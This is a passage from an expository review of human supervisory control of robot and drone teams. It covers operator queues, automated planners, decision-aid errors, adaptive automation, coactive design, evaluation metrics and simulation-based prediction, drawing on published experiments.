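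Asking for help can also take other robots away from their work, because a robot in a cave or tunnel may be out of radio range and need them to relay its signal to the operator. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) plans exploration, communication and assistance together. Robots meet at arranged times to exchange maps, and at least one returns to the operator within a set period, bringing any requests for help. The software then finds a path from the operator to the robot in trouble and places relay points along it, as far apart as the radio signal allows. It assigns robots to these points so that the last one arrives as early as possible. If there are too few robots, the operator can move closer.

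Even when the operator is free, the delay in this system therefore includes the time it takes for the request to reach the operator and for the relay robots to get into position. If there are many requests, most of the team could end up relaying signals instead of exploring.

### Sharing the queue between operators

With two operators, designers can give each one a separate group of robots or have both serve a single pool. In simple queueing models, the pool gives shorter waits. Suppose eight drones each send an image every 40 seconds, and two operators each take an average of 8 seconds per image. With four drones each, both operators are busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 32 seconds, as before. If they share one queue, they are just as busy, but the average wait falls to about 14 seconds because no image waits for one operator while the other is free.

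This calculation leaves out the effort of coordinating. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2014), in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested both arrangements with 48 people in pairs. Each pair supervised 24 simulated robots that explored mostly by themselves. The pair had to find victims in the robots' video and mark them on a map. In half the pairs, each person supervised 12 robots, while the other pairs shared all 24.

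The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found or missed, or in the number of errors. Pairs who shared the robots reported lower workload, and the busier member of each pair was less heavily loaded. But these pairs spent more time talking, an average of 178 seconds per session compared with 53. Some agreed on who would take which robots, which partly recreated the separate groups. In the earlier search experiment that Lee and colleagues described, sharing 24 robots did not help pairs find more victims either.

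Gao and colleagues also tested whether the software should tell people to switch robots. Each pair completed one 25-minute session without notifications, one in which the software suggested switching after 30 seconds on the same robot, and one in which it also switched them to a random robot 5 seconds after the suggestion. The notifications did not change the number of victims found, but in pairs with separate robots they affected the average time between a victim appearing on camera and someone marking it. The average was 88 seconds with suggestions, 103 without notifications and 129 with forced switching. Gao and colleagues suggest that forced switching interrupted people's work and that people then needed time to understand the next robot.

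This fits Crandall's finding that people need time to understand a robot they have not chosen. But the software chose the next robot at random, so forced switching might still work if the software chose well. Pairs who shared their robots showed no significant effect, perhaps because one person could respond while the other was busy.

Gao and colleagues then used the experiment's data to build a queueing simulation of less balanced teams. When they made one operator up to six times slower, that operator's busy time rose to about three times the partner's if each had a separate group of robots, but only about 1.5 times if they shared a pool. The shared pool also worked better when one group of robots found most of the victims. When work arrived evenly, separate groups divided it more equally, especially if one operator in the shared pool made less effort and left tasks for the other.

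The simulation matched the experiment's results, but this is a weak test because the simulation's settings came from the same experiment. It also covered only two operators. Coordination would probably take more effort in a larger team, and software could take over some of it by assigning tasks. *Robust Task Scheduling for Multi-Operator Supervisory Control Missions* (Peters and Bertuccelli, 2016) addresses task assignment. For two people, a reasonable compromise is to give each a group of robots but let either help with the other's when a queue builds up.

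## Whether the three parts can be designed separately

Planning routes and operator tasks together, as Peters does, requires people who understand both. Many projects instead have roboticists build the drones and their planner, interface designers build the screens, and trainers prepare the operators. The groups can work at the same time, and the roboticists can later install a better planner without needing a new display.

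This division is sound if three premises hold:

1. Each part has properties that its designers can measure without the other two.
2. The parts affect each other only through known exchanges, such as images, status reports and commands.
3. Improving one part does not harm the whole.

Many components meet all three. Engineers can test a flight controller in a wind tunnel, and a better one affects the operator mainly by steadying the images, which rarely causes problems. Components that change what the operator does may not meet all three. In the maze experiment, for example, neglect time changed with the size of the team, although it looks like a property of the robots. In the queueing example, faster routes gave the operator more images than anyone could judge. The designers could have calculated that overload in advance from the arrival rate and the judging time, but they would find it much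 harder to predict how operators will change their behaviour.

### A better planner and a slower operator

Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, studied how automated path planning affects the people controlling robots. Pairs of participants used 24 ground robots to search a simulated disaster site for victims. In some pairs each person controlled 12 robots, while in others the two shared control of all 24. The robots either followed waypoints set by the participants or planned their own paths. Automated planning improved the search, but measures of how the participants worked suggested that it may weaken situation awareness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Teams for Teams*, a conference paper with the same design, describe the effects of dividing or sharing the robots as equivocal.

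*Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien) gives detailed results for 30 pairs who shared their robots, apparently in the same experiment. The planner sent each robot to places likely to reveal the most unexplored space, and participants drove a robot by hand only if it got stuck. Each pair searched for 25 minutes.

| Average per pair | Waypoints | Automated planning |
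|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 639 m² | 730 m² |
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Victims who passed through a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 s | 31 s |

Automation increased the number of victims found because the robots covered more ground. Automated robots kept moving, whereas pairs who set waypoints left three or four robots without instructions. The number of victims found per square metre did not differ significantly.

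The planner's designers could have measured the gain in area by themselves, but they would not have discovered the longer marking time. Marking time rose by about two-thirds when the robots' software changed and the display stayed almost the same, although it seems to be a property of the person and the display. This is direct evidence against the premise that designers can measure each part alone.

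The evidence about awareness is less clear. Wang and colleagues think that participants with automated robots understood the situation less well, because they missed more victims and took longer to mark them. But their robots moved continuously, which also gave them more chances to miss victims. Based on the density of victims in the building, the area explored by an automated team contained only about 21, so the 70 misses must include repeated appearances of the same people. If each victim found counts as one appearance, pairs marked about 19% of appearances with automation and 22% without it, a much smaller difference than in the raw count of misses. Participants with automated robots also marked victims' positions more accurately, which does not fit a general loss of awareness.

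The new planner also changed how pairs organised themselves. With automated planning, eight of the 15 pairs controlled all the robots jointly and three divided them. With waypoints, three pairs shared control and nine divided the robots. Wang and colleagues report that pairs who shared control found more victims, but most of those pairs also had automated planning, so the comparison partly measures the planner's effect.

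Whether the planner harmed the system as a whole depends on the mission. It clearly helped if the aim was to find as many victims as possible in 25 minutes. In a search for mines, however, people will later walk over the ground the robots have covered, so failing to mark one mine that appeared on camera could outweigh the benefit of finding several more.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

A similar tradeoff appears when automation advises the operator. Chen and colleagues' Army review summarises a 2008 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and co-workers in which an automated aid helped people diagnose faults and left them more capacity for another task. But about half of the participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. At the highest level of automation, participants also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

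*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a closely related experiment. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to find its cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked without help. A second group had an aid that gave a diagnosis, a third had one that also listed the actions to take, and a fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

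The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours and then misdiagnosed one. The researchers had warned participants that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Even so, 18 of the 42 people with an aid ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Carelessness explains only some of these errors. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a log of mouse clicks would have shown a complete check. However, they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while people who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the 11 looked at the data without really processing it.

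The aid still improved accuracy overall. With a correct aid, participants diagnosed almost 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without one. When the aid was wrong, about 57% of participants diagnosed the fault correctly. On these figures, an aid that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time would raise average accuracy. This estimate is rough, since people who often saw the aid fail would probably check it more carefully. It also gives every error the same weight, although one wrong repair in a space capsule might be fatal.

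Automating the repair made people less careful about the diagnosis. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but participants whose aid also carried out the repair identified faults in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. They also skipped more of the checks for the most complex faults. Designers could not have predicted this by testing the diagnostic software separately.

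### Bainbridge's ironies

When the aid was switched off, participants who had relied on it to carry out repairs were slightly worse at stabilising the oxygen level than before they had used it. The other aided groups had improved with practice. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, and the participants did not get worse at diagnosing faults. But they had used the aid for only two hours, whereas an operator may rely on a planner for years.

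In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer's own errors then become a major source of trouble. The operator is also left with whatever the designer could not automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are often the hardest, and the operator no longer gets to practise on the easy ones.

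Suppose an operator of the four drones takes manual control 200 times a month and loses a drone in 1% of cases, or two drones a month. A better planner then reduces the takeovers to one a month. The operator now takes over only when the planner cannot solve the problem, perhaps because a drone is caught between a mast and a cable in strong wind, and has barely flown since training. If the operator loses the drone in half of these cases, losses fall to one every two months.

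In this invented example, the planner is still a clear improvement, but takeovers fell by a factor of 200 and losses by only a factor of four. Regular simulator practice might recover some of the difference, so its cost belongs in the planner's budget. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony as a solution that increases the problem it is meant to reduce. The planner would meet that definition only if losses rose. The paper also applies the idea to training and procedures, so simulator practice could also increase the losses it is meant to reduce.

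Bainbridge was writing about factories where people had once done the work by hand. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, observes that many systems are now automated from the start. Someone who joins a drone team after an automated planner is introduced may never learn the skill that earlier operators risked losing.

### Adaptive automation

One way to keep operators in practice is to automate a task only when they are too busy to do it. In adaptive automation, software changes the division of work during the mission, often based on an estimate of the operator's workload. This makes it harder to satisfy the premise that the exchanges between the parts are known, because the operator's condition affects the robots or the display, which in turn affect that condition.

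Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, present such a system. Its full name is the Supervisory-Based Adaptive Human-Robot Teaming Architecture, and it works in a repeating cycle:

1. Sensors and neural networks estimate several kinds of workload every five seconds, much as in the OFFSET study.
2. Another network predicts the operator's performance one minute ahead.
3. If three successive estimates show overload, or predicted performance falls below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software automates the tasks that the operator is not currently doing.
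4. If three successive estimates show underload, or predicted performance rises above 0.85, the software returns the tasks to the operator.

The software also changes how it communicates. If the operator is speaking or the room is noisy, it delays a sound alert for five seconds. If the speech or noise continues, it uses only a visual signal. This is useful because automating a drone's route would do little for an operator who has trouble hearing an alarm during a radio call.

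Heard and colleagues tested SAHRTA with 18 people doing an expanded version of a NASA flight task, which involved no robots. Participants kept a moving target centred, corrected gauges, managed fuel tanks and answered radio messages at four separate workstations. Ten people had no adaptation. The other eight each tried two versions, one that adapted through both automation and changes in communication, and one that used only one of these.

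| During overload | None | Automation only | Communication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time fuel tanks stayed in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Gauge and light problems corrected | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time to answer the radio | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

Each adaptation alone helped participants manage the fuel tanks, but they did slightly worse with both than with neither. If this result is real, testing the two features separately would have wrongly suggested that they help when combined. But it could easily be chance, since apparently only four people used each single-adaptation version, and participants answered the radio fastest with both adaptations. There is stronger evidence that participants rated their workload lower during overload when they had some form of adaptation.

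#### How the loop can go wrong

The cycle can become unstable even if every component works as specified. Suppose a drone system measures workload from 0 to 100 and uses the OFFSET study's thresholds, with overload at 60 and underload at 25. Judging images adds 20 points and redirecting the system's four drones adds 45, so the operator's workload is 65. The software takes over all four routes, and workload falls to 20. That counts as underload, so the software gives the routes back to the operator, and workload rises to 65 again.

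This system keeps switching back and forth because each switch changes workload by 45 points and the acceptable range is only 35 points wide. Waiting for three estimates, as SAHRTA does to prevent rapid switching, would slow the cycle but not end it. A smaller step, in which the software took over only two routes, would end the cycle because workload would fall to about 43 and stay within the range.

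Heard and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can make the system oscillate, while a system that reconsiders every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for that long. They expect the best rate to depend on the task, so designers cannot choose it from the specification of the workload signal alone and need data from the actual work.

Each switch also takes effort. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) describes the "hand-over" burden when a person takes, gives up or resumes manual control, and argues that it makes repeatedly switching between manual and automated control a problematic long-term strategy. An operator busy with a difficult image might believe that the software is still routing drone 3 when it returned the task 20 seconds earlier, so nobody is choosing the drone's next site. The operator and the planner could also both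 redirect the drone.

SAHRTA uses icons to show which tasks are automated, and a drone interface could do the same. But an overloaded operator is most likely to miss a changed icon. It might be safer for the software to propose the switch, but answering the proposal would add to the operator's workload.

The parts in this example exchange a small number of well-defined signals, so the premise about known exchanges holds in a narrow sense. But it leaves out how each part responds over time, and two stable systems can become unstable when connected. Control engineers' usual methods for this problem need a model of both systems, and here one of them is a person who learns, tires and may start to anticipate the switches.

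### Taking the whole as the unit of analysis

These difficulties could be reasons to test the parts together more carefully. A more basic objection, from cognitive systems engineering, is that operator and machine are the wrong units to start from. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, contrast their approach with traditional studies of people and machines, which work mainly at a physical and physiological level. Their unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that together do the work, including noticing problems, making plans and adapting when conditions change. Sanderson, in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, treats the concept as fundamental to this tradition.

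On this view, the designer should start by asking how the joint system keeps finding good routes when the map is wrong or a drone fails, rather than whether the operator or the planner is better at finding a route. Some abilities are hard to assign to any one part. When the MARBLE supervisor corrected a run of misplaced objects, the robots had supplied the reports, the interface had let the supervisor compare them, and the supervisor had recognised the pattern. Measuring only the accuracy of the robots' reports would have missed the team's ability to recover from the error.

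*Design of joint systems* (2009) points out that the central idea, that people and technology form a functional unity, is not new. Cognitive systems engineering adds attention to knowledge and purpose. The older model, which treats person and machine as one control loop, can represent an operator's delay in correcting a drone's course, but not the operator's reason for choosing that course, such as a report of smoke.

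In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) raise a related objection to levels of autonomy. They argue that the concept is incomplete and insufficient for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because it neglects how team members depend on one another. The ten-level scale describes how much of a decision the machine takes over, but not what the person must know or provide for the machine to do its part well. The researchers' alternative, coactive design, starts from this interdependence.

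#### An interdependence analysis of one task

Suppose drone 2 has sent a blurred image of site 7, which has a tall mast beside it. The analyst breaks the task of getting a better image into steps and asks, for each step, what each side can do and how the other could help.

| Step | Drones and software | Operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the blur | Can measure sharpness at once, but not whether the blur hides anything important | Can judge this, but only after opening the image | An early warning while a drone is still nearby |
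| Decide whether to look again | Can calculate the delay to other sites | Knows why site 7 matters | The delay displayed beside the image |
| Choose a drone and route | Can do this quickly, but the mast is missing from the map | Can see the mast, but is slow at planning routes | A way to mark the mast, and a planner that uses the mark |
| Fly and take the image | Can do this alone in normal conditions | Can help if the drone gets stuck | A report if the flight fails, and a way to intervene |
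| Judge the new image | Can suggest areas to examine | Can decide, but may miss something | Both images side by side, with suggestions the operator can check |

Coactive design groups the resulting requirements under three headings. Observability means each side can see the relevant state of the other, such as the drone's failure to reach the site. Predictability means each can anticipate what the other will do, for instance from a displayed route. Directability means each can influence the other, as when the operator marks the mast or the software draws the operator's attention to a blurred image.

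Assigning the whole task to level 5, where the software proposes a drone and the operator approves, would hide most of this. The operator could approve a route through the mast because the approval button provides no way to tell the planner about it. Fixing this requires a new control in the interface, a change to the planner, and an operator who knows that marking obstacles is useful. Three separate groups might each have met their specification without providing any of these.

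The mast can appear in the table only if the analyst thinks of it. The table also does not show how often blurred images will arrive or how many drones the operator can supervise, so it cannot replace a queueing calculation. To fill it in, the analyst needs to know what the software and the operator can each do, which requires at least some separate measurement.

### Keeping the division and adding joint methods

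The reply to these objections is that the division is a way to organise expertise, so it does not have to describe how the system behaves. Few people can both prove that a route planner avoids collisions and design a sound experiment on vigilance. Specialists can keep their own methods if they jointly make the decisions that affect more than one part.

In *Cognitive Engineering*, Gersh, McKneely and Remington (2005) recommend that an interdisciplinary design team weigh hardware, software and human needs against each other. They argue that if designers do not combine these requirements, the operator has to do it on top of the actual job. CoSTAR's supervisor, for example, once had to copy coordinates from one program to another, which is integration work the designers had left unfinished.

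Several methods design the parts together. Macbeth and colleagues analysed the operator's decisions before engineers designed the algorithms, and Peters includes the operator's task load in the route planner. Designers can also simulate the operator and the machine together in software to try rare events without an expensive full-scale trial. Gersh and colleagues reported that such models were already very accurate in 2005 for one person using a simple device such as a cash machine, and promising for air traffic control. But they expected expert judgement to remain the main basis for design.

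A simulated operator who always checks diagnoses carefully will never follow a wrong one. Designers therefore need to measure real operators again when changes to the robots could alter what people attend to, practise or trust.

This suggests a way to decide how much joint work a change needs. A lighter battery casing probably needs none, but a planner that doubles the rate of images needs a calculation shared between the groups. If the planner also takes over decisions the operator used to make, it needs trials with people, including some in which the planner fails. The reply to the objections is convincing for a project that has the money and time for such trials, but the objections still hold for one that merely divides the system into three parts and assigns each to a contractor.

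### Different models, evidence and measures of success

Even a team that agrees to work together may have trouble combining its results, because the disciplines use the same words differently. The table is a simplification, since many researchers work in more than one tradition.

| Discipline | Typical model | Typical evidence | Typical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory and operations research | Equations for motion, waiting or cost | Proofs and simulations | A guaranteed limit or a lower cost |
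| Robotics and machine learning | Working software or a trained network | Trials on robots and standard tests | More tasks completed |
| Psychology and human factors | An account of how people perceive, decide or tire | Controlled experiments | A reliable difference in accuracy, workload or awareness |
| Human-computer interaction | A prototype and a description of its users | Usability trials | Fewer errors, faster work and better ratings |
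| Cognitive systems engineering | A description of goals, knowledge and tasks in one workplace | Observation and task analysis | People and machines that cope when conditions change |

The word "model" is especially easy to misunderstand. Gersh and colleagues distinguish a task model, which describes the decisions in a job and the information they require, from a model of the user, which predicts how a person will do the job and what errors they are likely to make. A control engineer who asks for "the operator model" probably wants an equation for the scheduler, but a cognitive engineer might supply a flowchart that is accurate and still useless to the scheduler.

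The curve that Bertuccelli and colleagues fitted may predict results well when operators choose their own search times, but its predictions could be wrong when a scheduler cuts searches short, because the curve does not show whether long searches cause misses. A psychologist would want to test this with an experiment that controls search time, but an engineer who judged the curve only by its fit might see no need for one.

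The disciplines also weigh evidence differently. Peters's proof of a limit on gaps in drone coverage is more general than any result from an experiment with 20 people, but it does not cover whether an operator will notice a missed contact. Cognitive systems engineers often study fewer people in more depth. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* lists think-aloud protocols, questionnaires and card sorting among their methods. Some of these overlap with ethnography, the long-term observation of people in their own setting, but cognitive systems engineers use them to study specific issues over limited periods and to guide a design directly. A week of observation in a control room might reveal a workaround that nobody would have thought to test, but it would not show how common the workaround is elsewhere.

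Disagreements about success are harder to settle with more data. In the search with 24 robots, a roboticist could point to the 14% increase in explored area, a rescue commander to the three or four extra victims found, and a human factors researcher to the slower marking and the 70 misses. All three would be right about the results. The project team has to decide how many missed sightings it would accept for a wider search, preferably before the roboticists choose what the planner should maximise.

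## Measuring and testing the whole system

Once a project team has agreed on what counts as success, it can give the whole system a mission score. Suppose there are 50 people at the sites the four drones visit, and the operator reports 30 of them. The score is 60%, but it does not show why the other 20 went unreported. The drones may never have photographed them, the interface may have hidden their images, or the operator may have misjudged the images. Each problem needs a different fix from a different group of designers.

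A log of each step helps show where the system missed people. If the drones photographed 46 of the 50 people and the interface displayed 44 of them, most of the misses occurred when the operator judged the images. The operator may still not be the cause, because the images may have been blurred or the display too small.

Testing each part separately doesn't show how well the whole system will perform. Suppose the drones photograph 45 of 50 people in one test, the interface displays 45 of the same 50 in another, and operators recognise 45 of them in a third. The whole system finds 45 people if all three parts fail on the same five, but only 35 if each part fails on a different five. Three scores of 90% are therefore compatible with any mission score from 70% to 90%. The mission score could be even lower if operators took the recognition test at a comfortable pace but the drones send images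 faster than anyone can judge them during the mission.

### Five classes of metric

Designers therefore need both kinds of measurement. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) sort metrics into five classes, extending the three that Crandall and Cummings had used for fan-out. Specific metrics depend on the mission, but the classes should apply to any supervisory control system.

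| Class | What it covers | Example with the four drones |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well the team achieves its goals | Share of the people at the sites whom the operator reports |
| Autonomous platform behaviour | How usable, accurate, reliable and independent the machines are | Share of planned images that the drones take without help |
| Human behaviour | How the operator divides attention and carries out each task | How long a stopped drone waits for the operator |
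| Human behaviour precursors | The mental and physical states behind that behaviour | Share of questions about the drones' status that the operator answers correctly |
| Collaboration | How well people and machines work together | Share of the planner's bad routes that the operator rejects |

Mission effectiveness shows how much the other results matter and helps to check them. Pina and colleagues think that if a team does well on its mission while the operator seems overloaded and unaware, a faulty or missing measurement is more likely than an unusually robust system.

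The platform class includes the usability of the machine's controls and displays, so the interface has no class of its own. Either a blurred camera or a cramped display could lower scores in this class. A project that divides its work into operator, agents and interface should therefore take at least one measurement of the agents and at least one of the interface.

Within human behaviour, the taxonomy separates how operators divide their attention among tasks from how they perform each one. For example, an operator might judge every image well but leave a stopped drone waiting for two minutes. The taxonomy also divides task performance into recognising a problem, deciding what to do and acting, so designers can see which step needs support.

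The precursors help explain the behaviour. For example, two displays might produce the same mission score even though one leaves the operator close to overload and likely to fail on a busier day.

Collaboration includes the operator's trust in the machines and understanding of how they work. With several robots or several people, it also includes coordination within each group. One measure of coordination among robots would be how long four drones take to redistribute their sites after one fails.

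Pina and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, at least one metric from each class. They checked three completed experiments from their own laboratory and found that none had included a metric for collaboration or platform behaviour. The experimenters had chosen popular measures that were easy to collect.

### Metrics that overlap or intrude

Adding more metrics does not always help. In one of the three experiments, participants supervised one or four simulated drones with different sound alarms. The experimenters measured workload with both NASA-TLX and the number of missed radio calls, and the two led to the same conclusion. They also counted the late arrivals that participants failed to notice, but nobody missed any, so this count could not distinguish between the alarms, although reaction times did.

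Extra metrics also increase the risk of a false finding. If an experiment tests ten unrelated metrics at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant even if nothing has changed. Overlapping metrics raise this risk less, but they can make one finding look like several. For example, if two reaction times rise and fall together, an improvement in both should count as only one reason to prefer an alarm.

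A metric can also miss part of what people do. In an experiment on planning routes across a planet's surface, the experimenters recorded how long participants spent modifying a route. This measure captured the strategy of 26 participants but missed that of the other eight, who compared alternatives by drawing several routes.

Pina and colleagues list questions for choosing among metrics: what each one costs, how often the event it measures will occur, whether it measures the intended quality, how much it adds to the other metrics, and how much it interferes with the task. These considerations can conflict when measuring awareness. Freezing the simulation to question the operator measures awareness fairly directly but interrupts the work. Timing the operator's response to a new threat avoids the interruption, but a slow response may also come from high workload, low skill or a deliberate decision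 to do something else first.

One solution is to use the intrusive method in a small study and check whether an unobtrusive metric gives similar results. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) compared several measures of task performance with participants' own ratings of their awareness and with an objective test of it. Participants marked hazardous areas on a tablet to help a robot swarm search for a target. One performance measure correlated with awareness. Because the study tried several measures, this correlation may be partly due to chance, so the measure needs a second test with new participants.

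### How test conditions multiply

Suppose the project team wants to compare four team sizes, three levels of automation and three interfaces. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions. At eight minutes each, a participant would need 4.8 hours to complete them all, not counting training or breaks. Running every condition three times would take 14.4 hours, and doing so in both good and bad weather would take 28.8.

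The team could instead divide the conditions among participants. Each person might use one interface at one level of automation, with all four robot team sizes, for 32 minutes. With 16 people for each of the nine combinations, the study would need 144 people. The total mission time would be 76.8 hours, the same as if 16 people had completed all 36 conditions. The sessions would be less tiring, but the team would be comparing interfaces across different people, so it could mistake a more skilled group for a better interface.

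In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme used this arrangement with the maze game. They assigned 64 people to four groups of 16. The first group had no decision support. The second had a vision aid that suggested two possible cities whenever the participant had to find one on the map, and it was right about 70–75% of the time. In the third, a robot that had been idle for 15 seconds chose its own goal unless the participant overruled it. The fourth had both forms. Everyone supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots.

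#### Small groups, practice and students

Sixteen people per group is typical for this kind of research but too few to detect modest improvements reliably. If individual scores had a standard deviation of three objects, the estimated difference between two groups of 16 would be uncertain by about two objects in either direction. Reducing that to one object would take about 64 people per group. In the maze study, participants with both forms of support collected significantly more objects than those with neither. The vision aid alone and the self-chosen goals alone also seemed to help, but neither difference was significant, which is not evidence that they had no effect.

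People also improve during a test. Performance in the maze levelled off after three practice sessions, so Crandall and colleagues gave all participants three before collecting data. They also varied the order of team sizes, because practice would have made larger teams look better if everyone had started with two robots and finished with eight. Varying the order balances out general improvement, but not every effect of practice. For example, people who learn waypoints first may use plays well afterwards, while people who start with plays may never learn to set a good route.

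The 16 participants in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* were all students, and 13 had some experience with robots. They worked in pairs, so the study had only eight independent results for anything a pair did together. Students are probably suitable for testing whether a warning is visible, but less suitable for testing whether an operator still checks the planner after relying on it for a year.

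According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2022 study by Robinson and co-workers compared human-robot search teams with fully autonomous ones in real-world conditions. Human intervention helped in some situations, such as redirecting robots to cover more ground, and was unnecessary or harmful in others. Because all the operators were experts, the study cannot show how much training people need before their interventions help.

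### A simulation that predicts new teams

Designers can reduce the number of trials by simulating the operator as well as the robots. A discrete-event simulation is a program that jumps from one event to the next, such as from a drone reaching a site to the operator finishing an image. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built one for a single operator and a mixed team of vehicles. It treats the operator as the server in a queue:

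1. The program draws the time until a vehicle next needs attention from a distribution fitted to earlier missions.
2. It adds a delay for the operator to notice, which is longest when the operator has been very busy or nearly idle.
3. It places the request in the queue according to the operator's priorities.
4. It draws the time the operator takes to deal with the request, and then moves on to the next one.

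The data came from 74 people who played a ten-minute online game. Only ten had experience with unmanned vehicles. Each player supervised five simulated vehicles, kept them away from threats and searched their camera images for objects. One group had five identical aircraft. A second had three of these aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles. The third had two of each type and a high-altitude aircraft that gathered information about new targets.

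The simulation's average score, waiting time and utilisation for all three groups fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the measured averages. But Nehme had built the simulation using data from the same groups, so this mainly shows that it could reproduce existing results.

In a harder test, the simulation used data from the second group to predict the results of other groups. It was accurate for the team of five identical aircraft, but for the most varied team it predicted too high a score and too low a utilisation. Participants with the most varied team had less to do, and they spent 27.6 seconds on each search, compared with 24.4 in the second group. They also prioritised different tasks. The predicted waiting time was accurate only because the errors from these two changes cancelled out.

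#### Testing the recommended designs

Nehme then used the simulation to recommend team sizes, giving slightly more weight to finding objects than to short waits. The recommendations were to remove one of the five identical aircraft and to add one aircraft to the most varied team. Nehme tested the first change with 14 new participants and the second with 17.

| Change in the average | Four identical aircraft instead of five: predicted | Observed | Six varied vehicles instead of five: predicted | Observed |
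|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found | −1.6 | +1.5 | About +2 | +1.5 |
| Utilisation (percentage points) | −8.6 | −5.3 | Small change | +2.4 |
| Waiting time | −12 s | −20 s | About +9 s | +9 s |

Nehme concludes that the trials confirmed the predicted benefits. They did confirm them for the smaller team's waiting time and utilisation. The predictions for the larger team were close, but none of its observed changes was statistically significant. The simulation wrongly predicted that the smaller team would find 1.6 fewer objects. The team found more, and although the gain was not significant, the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about one object fewer to four more, which excludes the predicted loss. The recommendation to remove an aircraft turned out well, but partly for a reason the simulation had not predicted.

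The trials also compared new participants with people from the original experiment. Nehme had not assigned people at random to the old and new designs, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

#### Finding the cause of a delay

A simulation can also help locate a problem, whereas a mission score only shows that one exists. With five identical aircraft, a search task waited 39.5 seconds on average in the simulation. Queueing caused 72% of the wait, and the operator's delay in noticing the task caused the other 28%. Halving the search time cut queueing time by 71%, while removing one aircraft cut it by 40%. A designer with these results would probably start by making searches faster.

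This division of the wait depends on the assumed link between utilisation and noticing. The measured reaction times supported that link for busy operators, who responded more slowly. The evidence was mixed at low utilisation, where response times rose in the second group but fell in the third.

### Predicting the effect of a new aid

Crandall and colleagues similarly tried to predict how decision support would change results in the maze. They built their model using only data from the group without support. As in Crandall and Cummings's earlier simulation, the logs supplied samples of how robots behaved with and without a participant's help and how participants chose the next robot. The model included 22 situations a robot could be in, such as waiting for a goal or leaving the maze by a known route.

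They predicted the effect of the vision aid by shortening the part of each sample in which a participant searched for a city. A separate test had shown that the aid saved about five seconds. They predicted the effect of self-chosen goals by replacing any idle time beyond 15 seconds with the behaviour of a robot that had just received a goal. For the combined design, they made both changes. They averaged 5,000 simulated missions for each prediction, then adjusted the predictions for the errors the model had made in reproducing the original group.

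They compared the predicted numbers of objects collected and robots lost with the results for each of the four team sizes, making eight comparisons per design.

| Design | Predicted gain in score | Predictions within the observed 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vision aid | 15–26% | 8 of 8 |
| Self-chosen goals | 4–23% | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 16–59% | 7 of 8 |

The model also correctly predicted that the vision aid would help small teams more than self-chosen goals would. This helps a designer who can include only one of them. The designer can also change the value of a robot in the model without running new trials. If the improved robots cost twice as much, so that each loss counts double, the predicted gain from both features falls to 9–36%.

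Twenty-two successes in 24 comparisons is a good result, but the test was not very strict. With only 16 people per group, the confidence intervals were wide. Neither feature alone had significantly improved performance, so a prediction of no change might have passed some of the same comparisons. For the combined design, the model also overestimated performance at all four team sizes, predicting too many objects and too few losses. This suggests that the two features help less together than their separate effects imply.

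In one of the two failures, the model predicted that self-chosen goals would reduce the number of robots lost from teams of two, but losses rose. Crandall and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the robots too much, although they had no direct evidence for this and the rise was not significant. The model could not represent trust. It assumed that people would behave as before, except where the researchers had edited the samples.

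### When a model can replace a trial

Both models work best when a new design changes the amount of work but not how people approach it. They become less reliable when operators change their priorities, check less often or take longer because they have time to spare. Low workload is especially difficult to model. When Nehme applied the queueing simulation to earlier data from the maze, it underestimated how busy participants were with two robots, because the participants created extra work for themselves.

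Each model also suits only certain kinds of task. Nehme's simulation handles one decision at a time, so it does not suit skilled manual work such as steering, where people plan the next movement while making the current one. The model by Crandall and colleagues assumes that the robots work independently and that the operator commands them one by one, so it could not predict how a swarm would respond to a group command.

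Errors in the inputs make any such model's predictions less accurate. In Nehme's simulation, a 20% error in the average search time produced a 25% error in waiting time. A designer who has only guessed how long operators will need should therefore not rely on the exact prediction.

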